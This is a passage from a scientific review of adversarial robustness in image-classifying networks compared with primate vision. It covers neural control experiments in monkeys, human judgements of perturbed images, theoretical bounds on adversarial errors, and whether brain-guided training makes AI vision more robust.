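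McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) followed with a larger study, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*. They used scans of four people who had each viewed the same 1,000 photographs three times, and studied three brain regions that respond most strongly to faces, bodies and scenes, respectively. They fitted readouts to 14 standard networks and to several versions of ResNet-50 trained with different amounts of adversarial perturbation. The brain responses to the photographs were measured, but all the effects of perturbations were simulated, because nobody was scanned while viewing an altered picture.

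The standard networks predicted the brain scans almost equally well, but they differed much more in how far their predictions moved when images were perturbed with an L2 budget of 5. A small pilot test suggested that people could not detect perturbations of this size. One perturbation of a face photograph pushed the predicted response of the face region far outside its expected range, while a shuffled version of the same perturbation had very little effect. The robust networks' predictions moved less than those of the standard networks.

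McNeal and Ratan Murty then asked whether the models were sensitive to the same changes. They designed a one-step perturbation on each model and applied it to the others. Among standard networks, a perturbation that strongly affected one model hardly affected the rest. For each model, they also calculated up to 50 directions of pixel change that most affected its predictions for 50 small volumes of brain tissue. These sets of directions overlapped little between standard networks and more between robust ones.

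The comparison favours the robust networks, though, because they all had the same architecture, while the standard networks had many. Networks might share sensitive directions simply because they share an architecture. A fairer test would compare robust networks with different architectures, or standard and robust networks with matched architectures.

The team also enlarged each perturbation until it had the same predicted effect on the model used to design it. Robust networks needed larger perturbations, and these transferred better to other models. Those aimed at the face region made pictures look either more or less like faces, and some aimed at the scene region turned people into background. Perturbations from BLIP2, the most stable of the standard networks, made no such visible changes. Random noise of the same size had less effect than the robust networks' perturbations, so size alone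 can't explain the better transfer. A stricter control would enlarge a standard network's perturbation to the same size, because that perturbation, unlike noise, is designed to change the response.

McNeal and Ratan Murty conclude that robust networks better capture the brain's local coding directions, but acknowledge that new experiments must test their predictions. Their simulations show that robust networks agree more with one another, which doesn't establish that they agree more with a brain. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, robust networks agreed strongly with each other but matched monkey V4 and IT no better than standard networks did. Their average correlation with the monkeys was less than half the 0.57 correlation between the two monkeys. These results come from unperturbed pictures, so they don't measure local agreement,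 but they show that similar training can make networks converge on a solution different from the brain's.

A model's stability also doesn't show that its sensitivity matches the brain's. A model that gave the same prediction for every picture would be perfectly stable but useless. Real IT sites respond to some perturbations that people cannot detect, so an accurate model should have some sensitivity too, and only recordings can show how much.

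### Measured control in monkey visual cortex

Prince and colleagues made such recordings in the face patches of IT and fitted their standard and robust models to responses to 800 photographs. At many sites, the two models predicted responses to new photographs almost equally well, but the robust model was much better at designing series of images that moved a site's response from suppression to excitation.

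Judging by the correlations between intended and measured firing, the robust network's predictions explained roughly 73% of the variation along these sweeps in the first monkey and 51% in the second, compared with 22% and 9% for the standard network. The gap between the two networks' correlations was also large compared with the standard deviation across sites, which was 0.06 to 0.19 depending on the monkey and the model. In the images, the robust network mostly strengthened the contours of faces, while the standard network relied more on textures such as hair and fur, which fits the example of c and f.

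A correlation does not depend on scale, however. A site whose firing changed by only a tenth of the intended amount could still score close to 1 if the change was regular. The sweeps therefore test the direction of the model's gradient more than its length. The team also set target firing rates instead of limiting pixel changes, so it tested the directions beyond a tiny step from a photograph.

These sweeps tested each model on its own images, and the standard network's images might have been unusual in a way that weakened every response. The team's second test avoids this problem by using *controversial stimuli*, images designed so that two models make opposite predictions about the same picture. The robust network's advantage in that test held in both monkeys.

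Ten sites in face patches are a narrow sample, and outlines may affect neurons that respond to faces more than they affect other neurons. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* describes a larger study that covered several visual areas. All its networks except AlexNet predicted responses to natural photographs about equally well. The adversarially trained networks again controlled neurons best, with correlations above 0.8 at some recording channels. Their images looked "shape-like", while those from other networks looked "texture-like". According to Wang and colleagues, models that fail at control also tend to add fine detail that neurons respond to weakly.

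According to the Kempner Institute, hundreds of models predict visual responses equally well, so a test that can separate them is valuable. These experiments are much stronger evidence that robust training improves local agreement than the fMRI simulations are, because the effects were measured in neurons. The model and the brain may still differ, since even the robust network did not explain about half of the variation in the second monkey's responses, though some of that was probably recording noise.

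### Attacks that miss the features people use

Agreement with neurons would be less useful if robust networks depended on parts of the picture that people ignore. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested 283 networks for this kind of mismatch. For each of 1,000 photographs, they searched for the smallest L2 change that altered a network's answer, then compared where the change fell with a map of the parts people had found useful for recognizing the object. The maps usually highlighted features such as animals' faces or the wheels of cars.

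More accurate networks took larger perturbations to fool (a rank correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and perturbation size), but those perturbations overlapped less with the features people use (a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy and overlap). The most accurate network, which classified 89.6% of pictures correctly, had an overlap of −0.15, so its perturbations tended to fall on parts that people found less useful. A network with 79.0% accuracy had an overlap of 0.38. Needing a larger perturbation to fool a network is therefore not evidence that it relies on the features people use.

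The team also trained four robust versions of ResNet-50, which were partial exceptions to this pattern. They withstood large perturbations, and the attacks that succeeded overlapped moderately with the human maps. But these attacks still changed the surroundings at least as much as the object. This would be expected if adversarial training leaves in place any background feature that is too large to reverse with a small perturbation.

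Linsley and colleagues got better overlap with a method called the neural harmonizer, which penalizes a network during training when its gradients differ from the human maps. A harmonized ResNet-50 withstood an average change of 14.7, compared with 24.0 for an adversarially trained one, but was 14% more accurate on ordinary pictures. Successful attacks on harmonized networks changed, for instance, a monkey's face but not the rest of the picture.

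Part of that success follows from the method. The harmonizer trains gradients to match the maps, and the attack follows the gradients, so the training comes close to directly rewarding a high overlap, although the test used new photographs. The maps also show only where people look for evidence. A perturbation on a monkey's face would count as overlap whether it made the face resemble another animal or merely added texture. Linsley and colleagues argue that well-placed attacks would mislead people too, but their study compared perturbations with maps and did not ask viewers to classify the attacked pictures.

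### Pictures that divide robust networks

The November 2026 experiment by Reznik and colleagues is the most direct challenge to the idea that robust networks categorize pictures as people do. Like Prince and colleagues, they used controversial stimuli, but they measured people's answers instead of neurons' responses.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte had tried this in 2020 with handwritten digits and small photographs. When a standard and a robust network classified a picture differently, people's answers tended to match the robust network's. But when two robust networks differed, the pictures were often unrecognizable, so people's answers revealed little about the boundaries between categories.

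To get recognizable pictures, Reznik and colleagues searched among the outputs of BigGAN, a network that generates realistic images. Its output depended on 130 numbers, two of which controlled the mixture of two target categories. For each picture, they assigned category A to one classifier and category B to another, and minimized

−log p₁(A) − log p₂(B),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to their assigned categories. The search tried 22 sets of numbers at a time, shifted towards those with the best scores, and ran for up to 500 rounds. It needed no gradients, so any weakness in the classifiers' gradients could not mislead it.

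The team used four robust classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, which make six pairs. There were eight categories, including lion, golden retriever, race car and container ship, so each pair could be assigned two different categories in 56 ways. With three pictures for each combination of pair and categories, there were 1,008 pictures in total. Ten people judged every picture, with no time limit.

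| Predictor of one person's answer | Pictures | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Designed to make it disagree with another | 48.6–51.3% |
| Each of the four classifiers | Designed with two of the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers | All | 60.7–73.2%, average 67.3% |
| One other person | All | 81.3% |
| Majority of nine other people | All | 85.9% |

In the first row, the two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so every human answer matched exactly one of them. The average across the four classifiers therefore had to be about 50%, however closely they resembled people in general. The same constraint applies to the pictures on which all ten people agreed, where the classifiers scored 45.3% to 54.5%, and to the answers people marked as certain, where they scored 48.0% to 52.6%.

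One classifier could have done much better than the others under this design, but none did. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose answers followed one classifier's preferences, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%, even on pictures designed to expose it. So each classifier has clear errors that a search can find, but the first row doesn't show how common they are.

Classifiers that were not used to design a picture give a better idea of the remaining gap between models and people. The 17 additional classifiers agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, 14 percentage points less than another person did. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the classifiers exceeded chance by a little over half as much as people did. They agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people.

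This comparison is still somewhat biased against the networks, because the search selected pictures on which robust classifiers disagree and no one ran an equivalent search for people. People might agree less if someone could run the same search on an individual viewer. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that there may be errors specific to one person, which their experiment could not find.

They also scored the classifiers from −1 to 1, giving more weight to confident answers. The convolutional networks ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L scored 0.10 and 0.15, a weak but statistically significant agreement with people. The two transformers' scores were not significantly above zero. This is some evidence that the classifiers partly agree with people about which pictures are clear, even where their answers conflict.

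Among the 17 additional classifiers, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with size, ordinary accuracy or robustness, measured as accuracy under attack. With only 17 networks, all of them robust, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. It also included no standard networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training brings networks closer to people than ordinary training does.

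The results do rule out the claim that robust networks now match people. Adversarial training constrains a classifier's answers only near its training photographs, here within four levels per pixel value, and the generated pictures were not limited to that region. Reznik and colleagues suggest that networks trained to model what pictures of each category look like might do better, as some did in the 2020 tests on small pictures. They also caution that their results may not extend to other kinds of robust training, such as the L2 training used for the guide models in the experiments on people and monkeys.

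### Necessary, sufficient or neither

A robust model can still be sensitive to different image changes than the brain is. Adversarial training limits how much a small change can affect the model's output, but it doesn't specify which changes should still affect it. A network can meet that limit by relying on the background or on parts of an object that have little effect on how people and neurons respond.

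A model must be as stable as a neuron to agree with it fully, because full local agreement requires their gradients to have the same length. IT sites appeared about ten times less sensitive than a standard network's units. If even part of that difference is real, an encoding model that inherits the network's full sensitivity can't match those sites completely. Partial agreement doesn't require robustness, since the standard network's images still changed neurons' responses in roughly the intended order, though much less reliably.

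Adversarial training is only one way to produce the required stability. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* finds that guiding a network with neural data makes it more robust, and the harmonizer does something similar with human maps. Neither result shows that these networks can be used to control neurons. Testing them in the same sweeps as adversarially trained networks would show whether the advantage in monkeys comes from adversarial training itself or from any method that makes a network less sensitive to fine detail.

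## Whether brains and machines share a vulnerability

The experiments on monkeys and people have led researchers to a larger claim, that brains and machines share a weakness. Gaziv and colleagues argued in 2023 that if robust networks are about as sensitive to small perturbations as people are, then people must also have the undetected "bugs" that those networks still have. In full, the argument has four premises:

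1. Perturbations designed on networks move the responses of brains and people in the predicted direction.
2. The perturbations are too small to change what the picture shows.
3. They work because both systems respond to the same features.
4. The effects are of comparable size.

The conclusion that brains and machines share a vulnerability can mean three things. It may mean only that both have adversarial images, which requires that some small change to a picture misleads people without changing its content. It may mean that the same images mislead both, which also requires that perturbations carry over from networks to people. Or it may mean that both fail for the same reason, which also requires shared features. None of these claims requires the effects to be of similar size in people and networks, but the size of the effect in people determines how serious their weakness is.

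Recordings from single neurons provide the clearest evidence that small designed changes to an image can strongly affect a brain. Guo and colleagues found that the effect grew at every recorded site as they raised the limit on perturbation size from 1 to 10. At three sites they tested 100 photographs individually and found effective perturbations for most of them. But a neuron has no correct firing rate, so a large change in firing is not a mistake. To find out whether primates make mistakes, researchers have to test their judgements, and nearly all the evidence on judgements comes from people.

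### The same images on both systems

The perturbations mostly change responses in the predicted direction. In monkeys, the model that Gaziv and colleagues used in 2025 generally ranked the target patterns correctly by how far its perturbations could push neural activity towards them, but it overestimated the size of the changes. People chose the intended animal 60% of the time when the perturbation was designed with a robust network, and perturbations designed with standard networks shifted their choices by a few percentage points.

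These results depend heavily on which network is used to design the images. Yuan and colleagues found that perturbations designed to fool 14 standard networks at once barely affected the monkeys or people they tested. The experiments therefore show that some networks, but not necessarily machines in general, share sensitivities with primates.

Yuan and colleagues also tested all their altered faces and noise patterns on the networks and compared the results with those from primates. Across methods, success on networks was negatively correlated with success on primates in three of six comparisons. Across individual pictures, the correlation was always positive, but in five of six cases it was lower than the correlation between monkeys and people. Perturbations designed through the model of monkey neurons did work on both primates and networks. They changed most people's answers in the human-to-monkey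 direction and fooled the networks 80% to 100% of the time. However, that model was built on one of the 14 networks, so some of this success on networks was to be expected.

Bartoldson and colleagues provide the most direct count of shared errors. Their best robust network misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 attacked pictures, which three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 then labelled. For 1,902 of these pictures, at least two of the four labellers, or one confident person, still gave the original label. Of the other 727, 39% led most of the people to the same wrong answer as the network. People therefore shared the network's error on about 11% of the pictures it misclassified. Three people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that people do not share most of the errors made by even a very robust network.

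Success against several networks doesn't predict an effect on people either. For several kinds of attack, *SCOOTER* (2025) found no consistent relation between how visible an adversarial image's changes were to people and how many of four other networks the image fooled. The comparison didn't cover the labels people gave, but it suggests that an attacker can't replace tests on people with tests on other networks.

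### Comparing the sizes

| Comparison | Measure | Primates relative to networks |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, human face to monkey face | L2 norm that changes half the answers | 19 times larger |
| Yuan and colleagues, monkey face to human face | L2 norm that changes half the answers | 11 times larger |
| Yuan and colleagues, noise to human face | L2 norm that changes half the answers | 9 times smaller |
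| Guo and colleagues, standard network | Change in a unit's response at the same budget | About 10 times smaller |
| Guo and colleagues, robust networks | Change in a unit's response at the same budget | Slightly larger |
| Gaziv and colleagues, 2023, robust network | L2 norm that disrupts the same share of answers | About 2 times larger |

Yuan and colleagues emphasized a hundredfold gap between people's and networks' thresholds in mean squared error, but the gap is smaller in L2 norm, which scales with the square root of that error. For human-to-monkey changes, people's threshold of 750 is 357 times the networks' 2.1 in mean squared error, but about 19 times as large in L2 norm.

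Even the smaller ratios probably exaggerate human stability, because the team could optimize its attacks on the networks much more directly than its attacks on people. Yuan and colleagues call their ratio a likely overestimate for this reason. If a better attack halved the L2 norm needed to change people's responses, the ratio of 19 would fall to 9.5. The recordings from IT have the same bias.

Turning noise into a face reversed the ranking, partly because the test for the networks was stricter. The human threshold of 70 is also an extrapolation, because the team only tested values from 200 to 800.

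The figures for single units can't be combined with those for people's answers. A unit that changes a tenth as much as another at a given budget would need ten times the budget to match it only if its response grew in proportion to the perturbation. The final decision can also be stable even when single units are sensitive.

People therefore seem roughly as stable as robust networks and considerably more stable than standard ones. But this match is weak evidence of a common mechanism, because engineers choose how robust to make a network. Training against larger perturbations generally makes a network's answers harder to change, so some perturbation size may produce human-like stability even if the network and people rely on different features.

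### Must every classifier have nearby errors?

Some theorists have tried to show that small perturbations must be able to change any classifier's answers, whether the classifier is a person or a machine. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, considered every possible picture of a given size, including random static. A classifier sorts these pictures into classes. Take any class that contains at most half of them, and any fraction r. Dai and Gifford proved that fewer than a fraction r of the pictures in the class keep their label under every change up to an L2 norm of

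√(2 ln(2/r)) + 2n√h / 2ᵇ,

where n is the picture's width in pixels, h is the number of colour values per pixel, and b is the number of bits used to store each value. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels with 8 bits per value, and with r set to 1%, the two terms are 3.3 and 3.0. More than 99% of the pictures in the class can therefore change class under a perturbation with a norm of at most 6.3. Two pictures of random static are typically about 158 apart.

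A second bound counts how many values have to change, by any amount:

2 + n√((h/2) ln(2/r)).

With the same numbers, this gives about 634 of the 150,528 colour values, or 0.4%. To prove the result, Dai and Gifford count changing a single value as one step from a picture to its neighbour. There are so many values that the pictures within a few hundred steps of a large set far outnumber the set itself. If many pictures in a class were more than a few hundred steps from any picture outside it, they and the pictures around them would all belong to the class but outnumber it, which is impossible.

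Dai and Gifford apply the theorem to people by imagining someone in a room with a monitor. The person gives each picture one label or none, and a computer stores the answer so that the same picture always gets the same label. Nearly all possible pictures look like static, so the person will probably leave at least half of them unlabelled. In that case, the labelled pictures form a class small enough for the theorem to apply, and more than 99% of them can lose their label through a change of at most 6.3.

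The proof is sound, but it establishes little about photographs. It weights all possible pictures equally, and photographs are such a tiny share of them that every photograph could belong to the stable 1%. It also shows that a picture can lose its label, which is different from its label changing from cat to dog. Most importantly, the theorem covers every way of dividing pictures into classes, including a perfectly correct one, so a small change that moves a picture into another class may have changed what the picture shows.

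Dai and Gifford's illustration fits this last interpretation. They add a line drawing of a parachute to a photograph and to random static, and a parachute is visible in both. Such a drawing alters few pixels, although they acknowledge that the change can still be large in L2 norm. For example, turning 367 pixels from black to white produces a norm of 33.

### From errors in noise to adversarial errors

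Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from real photographs instead. They added Gaussian noise, which shifts every value by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and assumed that the noise left the correct label unchanged. If a classifier mislabels a fraction μ of the noisy versions, and a flat boundary separates its right answers from its wrong ones, the nearest error lies at a distance of

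d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction μ of the area below it. For a small CIFAR-10 picture with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away, but a typical noisy version is 5.54 away, because only a small part of the noise points towards the boundary.

Real networks have curved boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula predicted the distance to their nearest errors fairly well. One network labelled 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be 0.246 from the original photograph, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. The noisy versions were about 31 away.

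The formula can also be applied to people. Suppose that noise with a norm of 30 makes people misclassify 1% of the noisy versions of a photograph, which is compatible with the small and statistically uncertain rise in errors that Gaziv and colleagues measured in 2023. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, σ is then 0.077 and the predicted distance is 0.18, about a tenth of the change made by turning one pixel from black to white. Nobody has found a perturbation close to that small that changes the category people report.

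Such a perturbation may not exist, because the formula assumes that the answer depends only on the picture. People sometimes give different answers to the same picture, and an error caused by inattention is not evidence about nearby pictures. People may also make no noise-related errors on an easy photograph. Ford and colleagues have a version of the formula that doesn't assume a flat boundary, but it shows only that at least half of the noisy versions of a photograph lie within the distance d of an error. It doesn't show how far the clean photograph is from one.

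### Why inevitable errors need not coincide

Even if adversarial images must exist for people, they need not be the same images that fool networks. Veerabadran and colleagues made this point in 2023 when discussing work by Ford and colleagues, and two simple classifiers illustrate it. Classifier A labels a picture "bright" if the average value in its left half is above the midpoint, and classifier B does the same with the right half. For 99% of all possible pictures, a perturbation of the left half with an L2 norm below 1 can change A's answer, but it never changes B's. Both classifiers are extremely sensitive, as the theorem by Dai and Gifford requires, but to different perturbations.

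Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that even simple attacks transfer among networks made robust by the same general approach, such as adversarial training. The networks' similar training is an obvious explanation. People have had no adversarial training, so when a perturbation works on both people and a robust network, the explanation must be different. It could be a shared defect or a shared ability to recognize objects.

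Brains and neural networks can also make different kinds of errors. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, used an artificial visual task in which they knew the true boundary between the classes. The network's errors on ordinary test pictures lay close to that boundary, where people also find the pictures harder. Its adversarial errors lay almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. When they allowed only changes that produced pictures the task itself could generate, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and most of the rest lay near the true boundary. People might make only the errors near the boundary, in which case both systems would have adversarial images but people would not share most of the network's errors.

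The evidence that people and standard networks respond to the same features is limited. Dujmović and colleagues argue that superficial cues explain much of the agreement Zhou and Firestone found, and Veerabadran and colleagues did not directly test the image statistics they consider the common cause. The evidence is stronger for robust networks. Perturbations made with them often look like parts of animals, and people who practised on pictures enhanced by such a network became better at recognizing unaltered ones.

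### A shared flaw or a shared ability?

The success of perturbations designed with robust networks is a problem for the argument that brains and machines share a vulnerability. If a perturbation works by adding a dog's muzzle and ears, it uses features that both systems recognize, but it also changes what the picture shows. A person or network that answers "dog" is then right, so the experiments would show a shared ability to recognize dogs.

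The 2023 results with random noise and longer viewing times fit this reading. Bartoldson and colleagues also examined the pictures that people and their network had misclassified in the same way, and concluded that these pictures clearly depicted the wrong class. People and networks share even this ability only partly, because Tramèr and colleagues found small edits that changed the digit people saw but not a robust network's answer.

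Those who think brains and machines share a flaw can reply that most of the original animal is still in the picture. People easily ignore random noise of the same size, so if a small patterned change overrides the remaining evidence for "cat", the visual system may be giving that change too much weight. This objection is reasonable if the altered picture still looks mostly like a cat on closer inspection, but it fails if the perturbation has replaced the parts that distinguish cats from dogs, because the remaining fur and background could belong to either animal.

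Perturbations from standard networks can hardly add recognizable content to an image, since they change each pixel value by only 2 levels. But they shift people's choices by only about two percentage points, and choosing one of two omelettes as the more cat-like isn't clearly a mistake. Other experiments found larger effects, but it is doubtful that their perturbations left the image content unchanged.

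Elsayed and colleagues showed people pictures briefly and found that the perturbation made errors more common. These pictures are the best candidates so far for a real shared error. If people with more time would name the original animal, and if the perturbations did not simply cover useful details, the results support the claim that the same images can mislead both systems. The later untimed test leaves both conditions in doubt.

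### Experiments that could separate the readings

Experimenters could avoid disputes about image content by choosing a task with a measurable answer, such as judging which of two lines is longer. They would train a robust network on this task and design perturbations that mislead it without changing the pixels of the lines, so the correct answer could still be measured with a ruler. If people misjudged the lengths in the direction the network predicted, and did so more often than with flipped versions of the same perturbations, people and the network would share a real error. The arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion could be used to check the method.

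A failure to mislead people would favour the view that the animal perturbations work by depicting the target, but would not prove it, because judging length may depend on different processes from recognizing animals. A companion experiment could use the animal pictures. One group would see each picture for 200 milliseconds and name it freely. Another would look for as long as they liked, name everything they saw, and outline the parts of each animal. If the perturbation added to a cat picture depicts a dog, the unhurried viewers should also report a dog, and should outline its ears and muzzle in roughly the same places. If the perturbation exploits a flaw of quick recognition, the unhurried viewers should report only a cat.

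Neither experiment would show that people and networks fail for the same reason. To show that, researchers would have to identify the feature responsible, such as a change to the contours, and remove it from the perturbation while keeping the overall size constant. If the feature is the common cause, removing it should weaken the effect in both people and networks much more than removing other features does.

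## Whether brain-like robustness is a sound target for AI

Some neuroscientists hope to make AI safer by giving it the robustness of the brain. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Patrick Mineault and colleagues describe the sensory systems of current AI as brittle and those of the brain as robust. They recommend building *sensory digital twins*, large encoding models of an animal's vision or other senses. Engineers could use a twin directly as a robust classifier. They could also study its inner workings to learn how the brain forms stable representations, and build the same method into AI.

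The proposal to give AI brain-like robustness depends on four claims: primate vision is more robust than current networks, that robustness resides in representations that experimenters can record, a network that copies those representations will become robust too, and more robust perception will make AI systems safer. Mineault and colleagues would copy only useful properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, because people also wage war and hold prejudices.

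### People and classifiers on the same attacked pictures

The best network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. Three people labelled the pictures it got wrong, and on average they gave the original label for about 64% of them. If people labelled all the other pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%.

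The best score has barely risen since. In *VanillaBench*, a July 2026 survey, Bunzel analysed 186 robust networks from RobustBench, the public leaderboard for such classifiers. The best CIFAR-10 network scored 75.28% under attack, and none of the CIFAR-10 networks was newer than 2024. On larger photographs, the best classifier that Reznik and colleagues used scored 62.3% at the usual budget of 4 levels. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating the previous record on such photographs by 11.4 points after adversarial training on a web-scale image collection. Strong networks of that time scored about 60%, so the new record was probably near 70%.

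More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how accuracy under attack grew with network size and the amount and quality of training data. Their fitted curves level off near 90%, and they estimate that reaching human performance on CIFAR-10 would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is up to a billion times as many as their best network needed, and would take 25,000 high-end processors about 3,000 years.

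People also cope well with some attacks that are easy to see. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified photographs overlaid with geometric patterns, and their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every difficulty level. Most of the five networks compared often did much worse, even at the easy level. The exception was a network fine-tuned on adversarial pictures.

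Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that accuracy scores do not capture the whole difference. They altered random noise until a network assigned more than 90% probability to a class such as "cat", then estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the maximum is 3,072 directions. The images that a standard network classified as cats varied in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of a single class varied in about 10. For the most robust networks, the figure was still about 250. Nearly all of the generated images look like noise to people, although the most robust networks produced a few recognizable horses, dogs and deer.

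According to Salvatore and colleagues, a set of pictures that extends in so many directions passes close to every other picture, so a small change to any picture is enough to reach the set. In their simplified model, where the set is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random picture to the set falls from about 500 when the set has few dimensions to about 50 when it fills the space. But a squared distance of 50 is an L2 norm of about 7, which is four times the maximum for a budget of 8 levels on pictures this small. The model therefore can't explain by itself why attacks within that budget succeed.

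The comparison with people is also indirect, because it uses ordinary photographs to represent all the images that people would call a cat. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a faint change in any of the 3,072 directions, so the full set of images that people would call a cat extends in all those directions too, though probably not far in most.

A bigger problem, which Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge, is that the attacker searched for the network's weaknesses, not the viewer's. When experimenters designed perturbations to target primates, including humans, the primates' advantage over networks shrank. Guo and colleagues found IT sites about as sensitive as the units of robust networks. In the 2023 experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, the perturbations needed to change people's answers were only about twice as large as those needed to change a robust network's.

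Attacks aimed at a network sometimes mislead people too. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a picture of a house altered towards "road" and one of the sea altered towards "mountain", each by at most 8 levels. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of labels, gave the same wrong answers as the network. Two pictures judged by one audience are weak evidence, but they fit the finding that some attacked pictures no longer match their labels. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed such pictures from their test, the network's score rose to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so the gap stayed at about 17 points.

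The first claim therefore holds when people are compared with standard networks, but people's lead over robust networks may last only until someone can attack people equally well.

### Whether recordings contain the robustness

The best evidence that brain recordings contain something useful comes from a method called neural guidance, which Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. A network learns to classify photographs while its penultimate layer also learns to resemble human brain scans from one area of the visual pathway. Researchers had tried this with seven areas, and guidance from higher areas made networks harder to attack than guidance from V1. Neither random signals nor real scans paired with the wrong photographs had this effect, so the networks must have learned something from how the brain responds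 to particular pictures.

Recordings from monkey IT led Guo and colleagues to question the common belief that mimicking primate representations makes machines robust. If faint perturbations can strongly change the response of an IT site, that response can't be what keeps perception stable. Stability could instead arise in later areas, and an engineer who copied only IT would then miss it.

These two findings are compatible, because IT appeared more stable than standard networks but no more stable than robust ones. Copying IT could therefore make a standard network much more robust without making it more robust than adversarial training does. Experiments with brain data have so far fit that expectation.

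### What networks gain from brain data

In an early attempt at brain-like robustness, *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) copied V1. It found that networks that better explained V1 responses also better withstood imperceptibly small attacks. It introduced VOneNets, which pass each picture through a simulation of V1 before an ordinary network classifies it. Mineault and colleagues report that accuracy under strong attack rose by 37.1 points for a ResNet-50 and 18.1 for AlexNet.

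In 2022, Dapello and colleagues used recordings from IT instead. They trained a network called CORnet-S to recognize objects while making its internal responses resemble those of 188 macaque neurons to 2,880 grey pictures. Mineault and colleagues report that accuracy under attack rose by 20.9 points on the same kind of picture and by 11.1 points on photographs from another collection. But the attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.001 or 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a quarter or half of one intensity level, while the usual limit is 4 levels. The experiment shows that brain data made a fragile network less fragile, but it is little evidence of how such training would help against attacks of the size that robust networks face.

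Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether networks that resemble the brain more closely generally resist attack better. They used 118 networks and 106 benchmarks from Brain-Score, a library that compares networks with neural recordings and human behaviour and also includes engineering tests. They attacked each network with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, at budgets of a quarter, a half and one level. A network's average match to neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Its average match to human behaviour explained 7.1%, and only at the smallest budget.

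Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better. Several of them test whether a network classifies objects by shape or by texture, and others compare its responses to textures with those of V1 and V2. But many of the behavioural benchmarks were negatively correlated with robustness at the two larger budgets, so an average over 106 benchmarks can hide both helpful and harmful kinds of resemblance. The study compared existing networks, most of which weren't built to match a brain, so it can't show how fitting a network to neural data would affect its robustness.

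Hoak and colleagues had to leave out all seven VOneNets because AutoAttack would not run on them, a failure they attribute to altered or masked gradients. *Gradient masking* means that a network's gradients no longer guide an attacker to the effective perturbations that exist, so the network can look robust until someone attacks it in another way. They suggest that earlier tests may have overstated the robustness of VOneNets for this reason. They did not report an attack that broke the VOneNets, so the size of any overstatement is unknown.

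If brain data does make networks more robust, a popular explanation is that it shifts them from fine detail to coarser structure. Shao and colleagues tested this by measuring which scales of detail the attacks on each network exploited. Among the guided networks and their controls, robustness rose with reliance on a middle band of detail, 28 to 56 cycles across the picture (rank correlation 0.98), which earlier work had found critical for human object recognition. The correlation with reliance on very coarse structure, below 3.5 cycles, was 0.87.

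They then trained new networks to rely on these bands. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they scrambled the arrangement of detail at every other scale, so that only the chosen band remained informative. The networks shifted to the intended band, but those that relied more on the middle band became less robust. Training networks to rely on coarse structure improved robustness modestly at best, even though it shifted their reliance much further than neural guidance had. Networks trained to rely on both bands were also less robust than ordinarily trained ones, and none of the changes made the networks' representations nearly as brain-like as neural guidance did. The guided networks' reliance on certain scales is probably a side effect of whatever they learn. Shao and colleagues suspect that the cause is how the brain arranges categories relative to one another, but they haven't yet tested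 which features of that arrangement matter.

Mineault and colleagues simulated how much imitating the brain could achieve in principle. An adversarially trained "teacher" network stood in for the brain, and a student network learned to classify simple one-dimensional digits. With the smallest training set, a student that learned only from labels got 45% right under attack. A student that also matched the teacher's internal responses to unaltered examples got 62%, and adversarial training without this matching reached 68%. Combining matching with adversarial training added at most about one point, and they estimate that doubling the computing power for adversarial training would add as much. When they repeated the simulation on CIFAR-10 and added noise to the teacher's responses, the benefit of imitation shrank and eventually disappeared.

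Real recordings are noisy, although a good digital twin could filter out some of the noise. The experimenters in the simulation also knew that their teacher was robust and could copy its layers directly, which may not be true of a brain. Mineault and colleagues themselves call the direct path from neural data to robust networks "rather narrow". They note that most studies compare brain-guided networks with standard ones, and that comparing them with robust networks would be more relevant to safety. They place more hope in learning principles from the brain that could inspire new algorithms.

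### Degree, errors and mechanism

"Brain-like robustness" could mean any of three targets, and evidence about one is little help in judging the others. A network might match the brain's *degree* of robustness, so that changing its answer takes an equally large perturbation. It might match the brain's *pattern of errors*, so that the same pictures mislead both. Or it might be stable because of the same *mechanism*.

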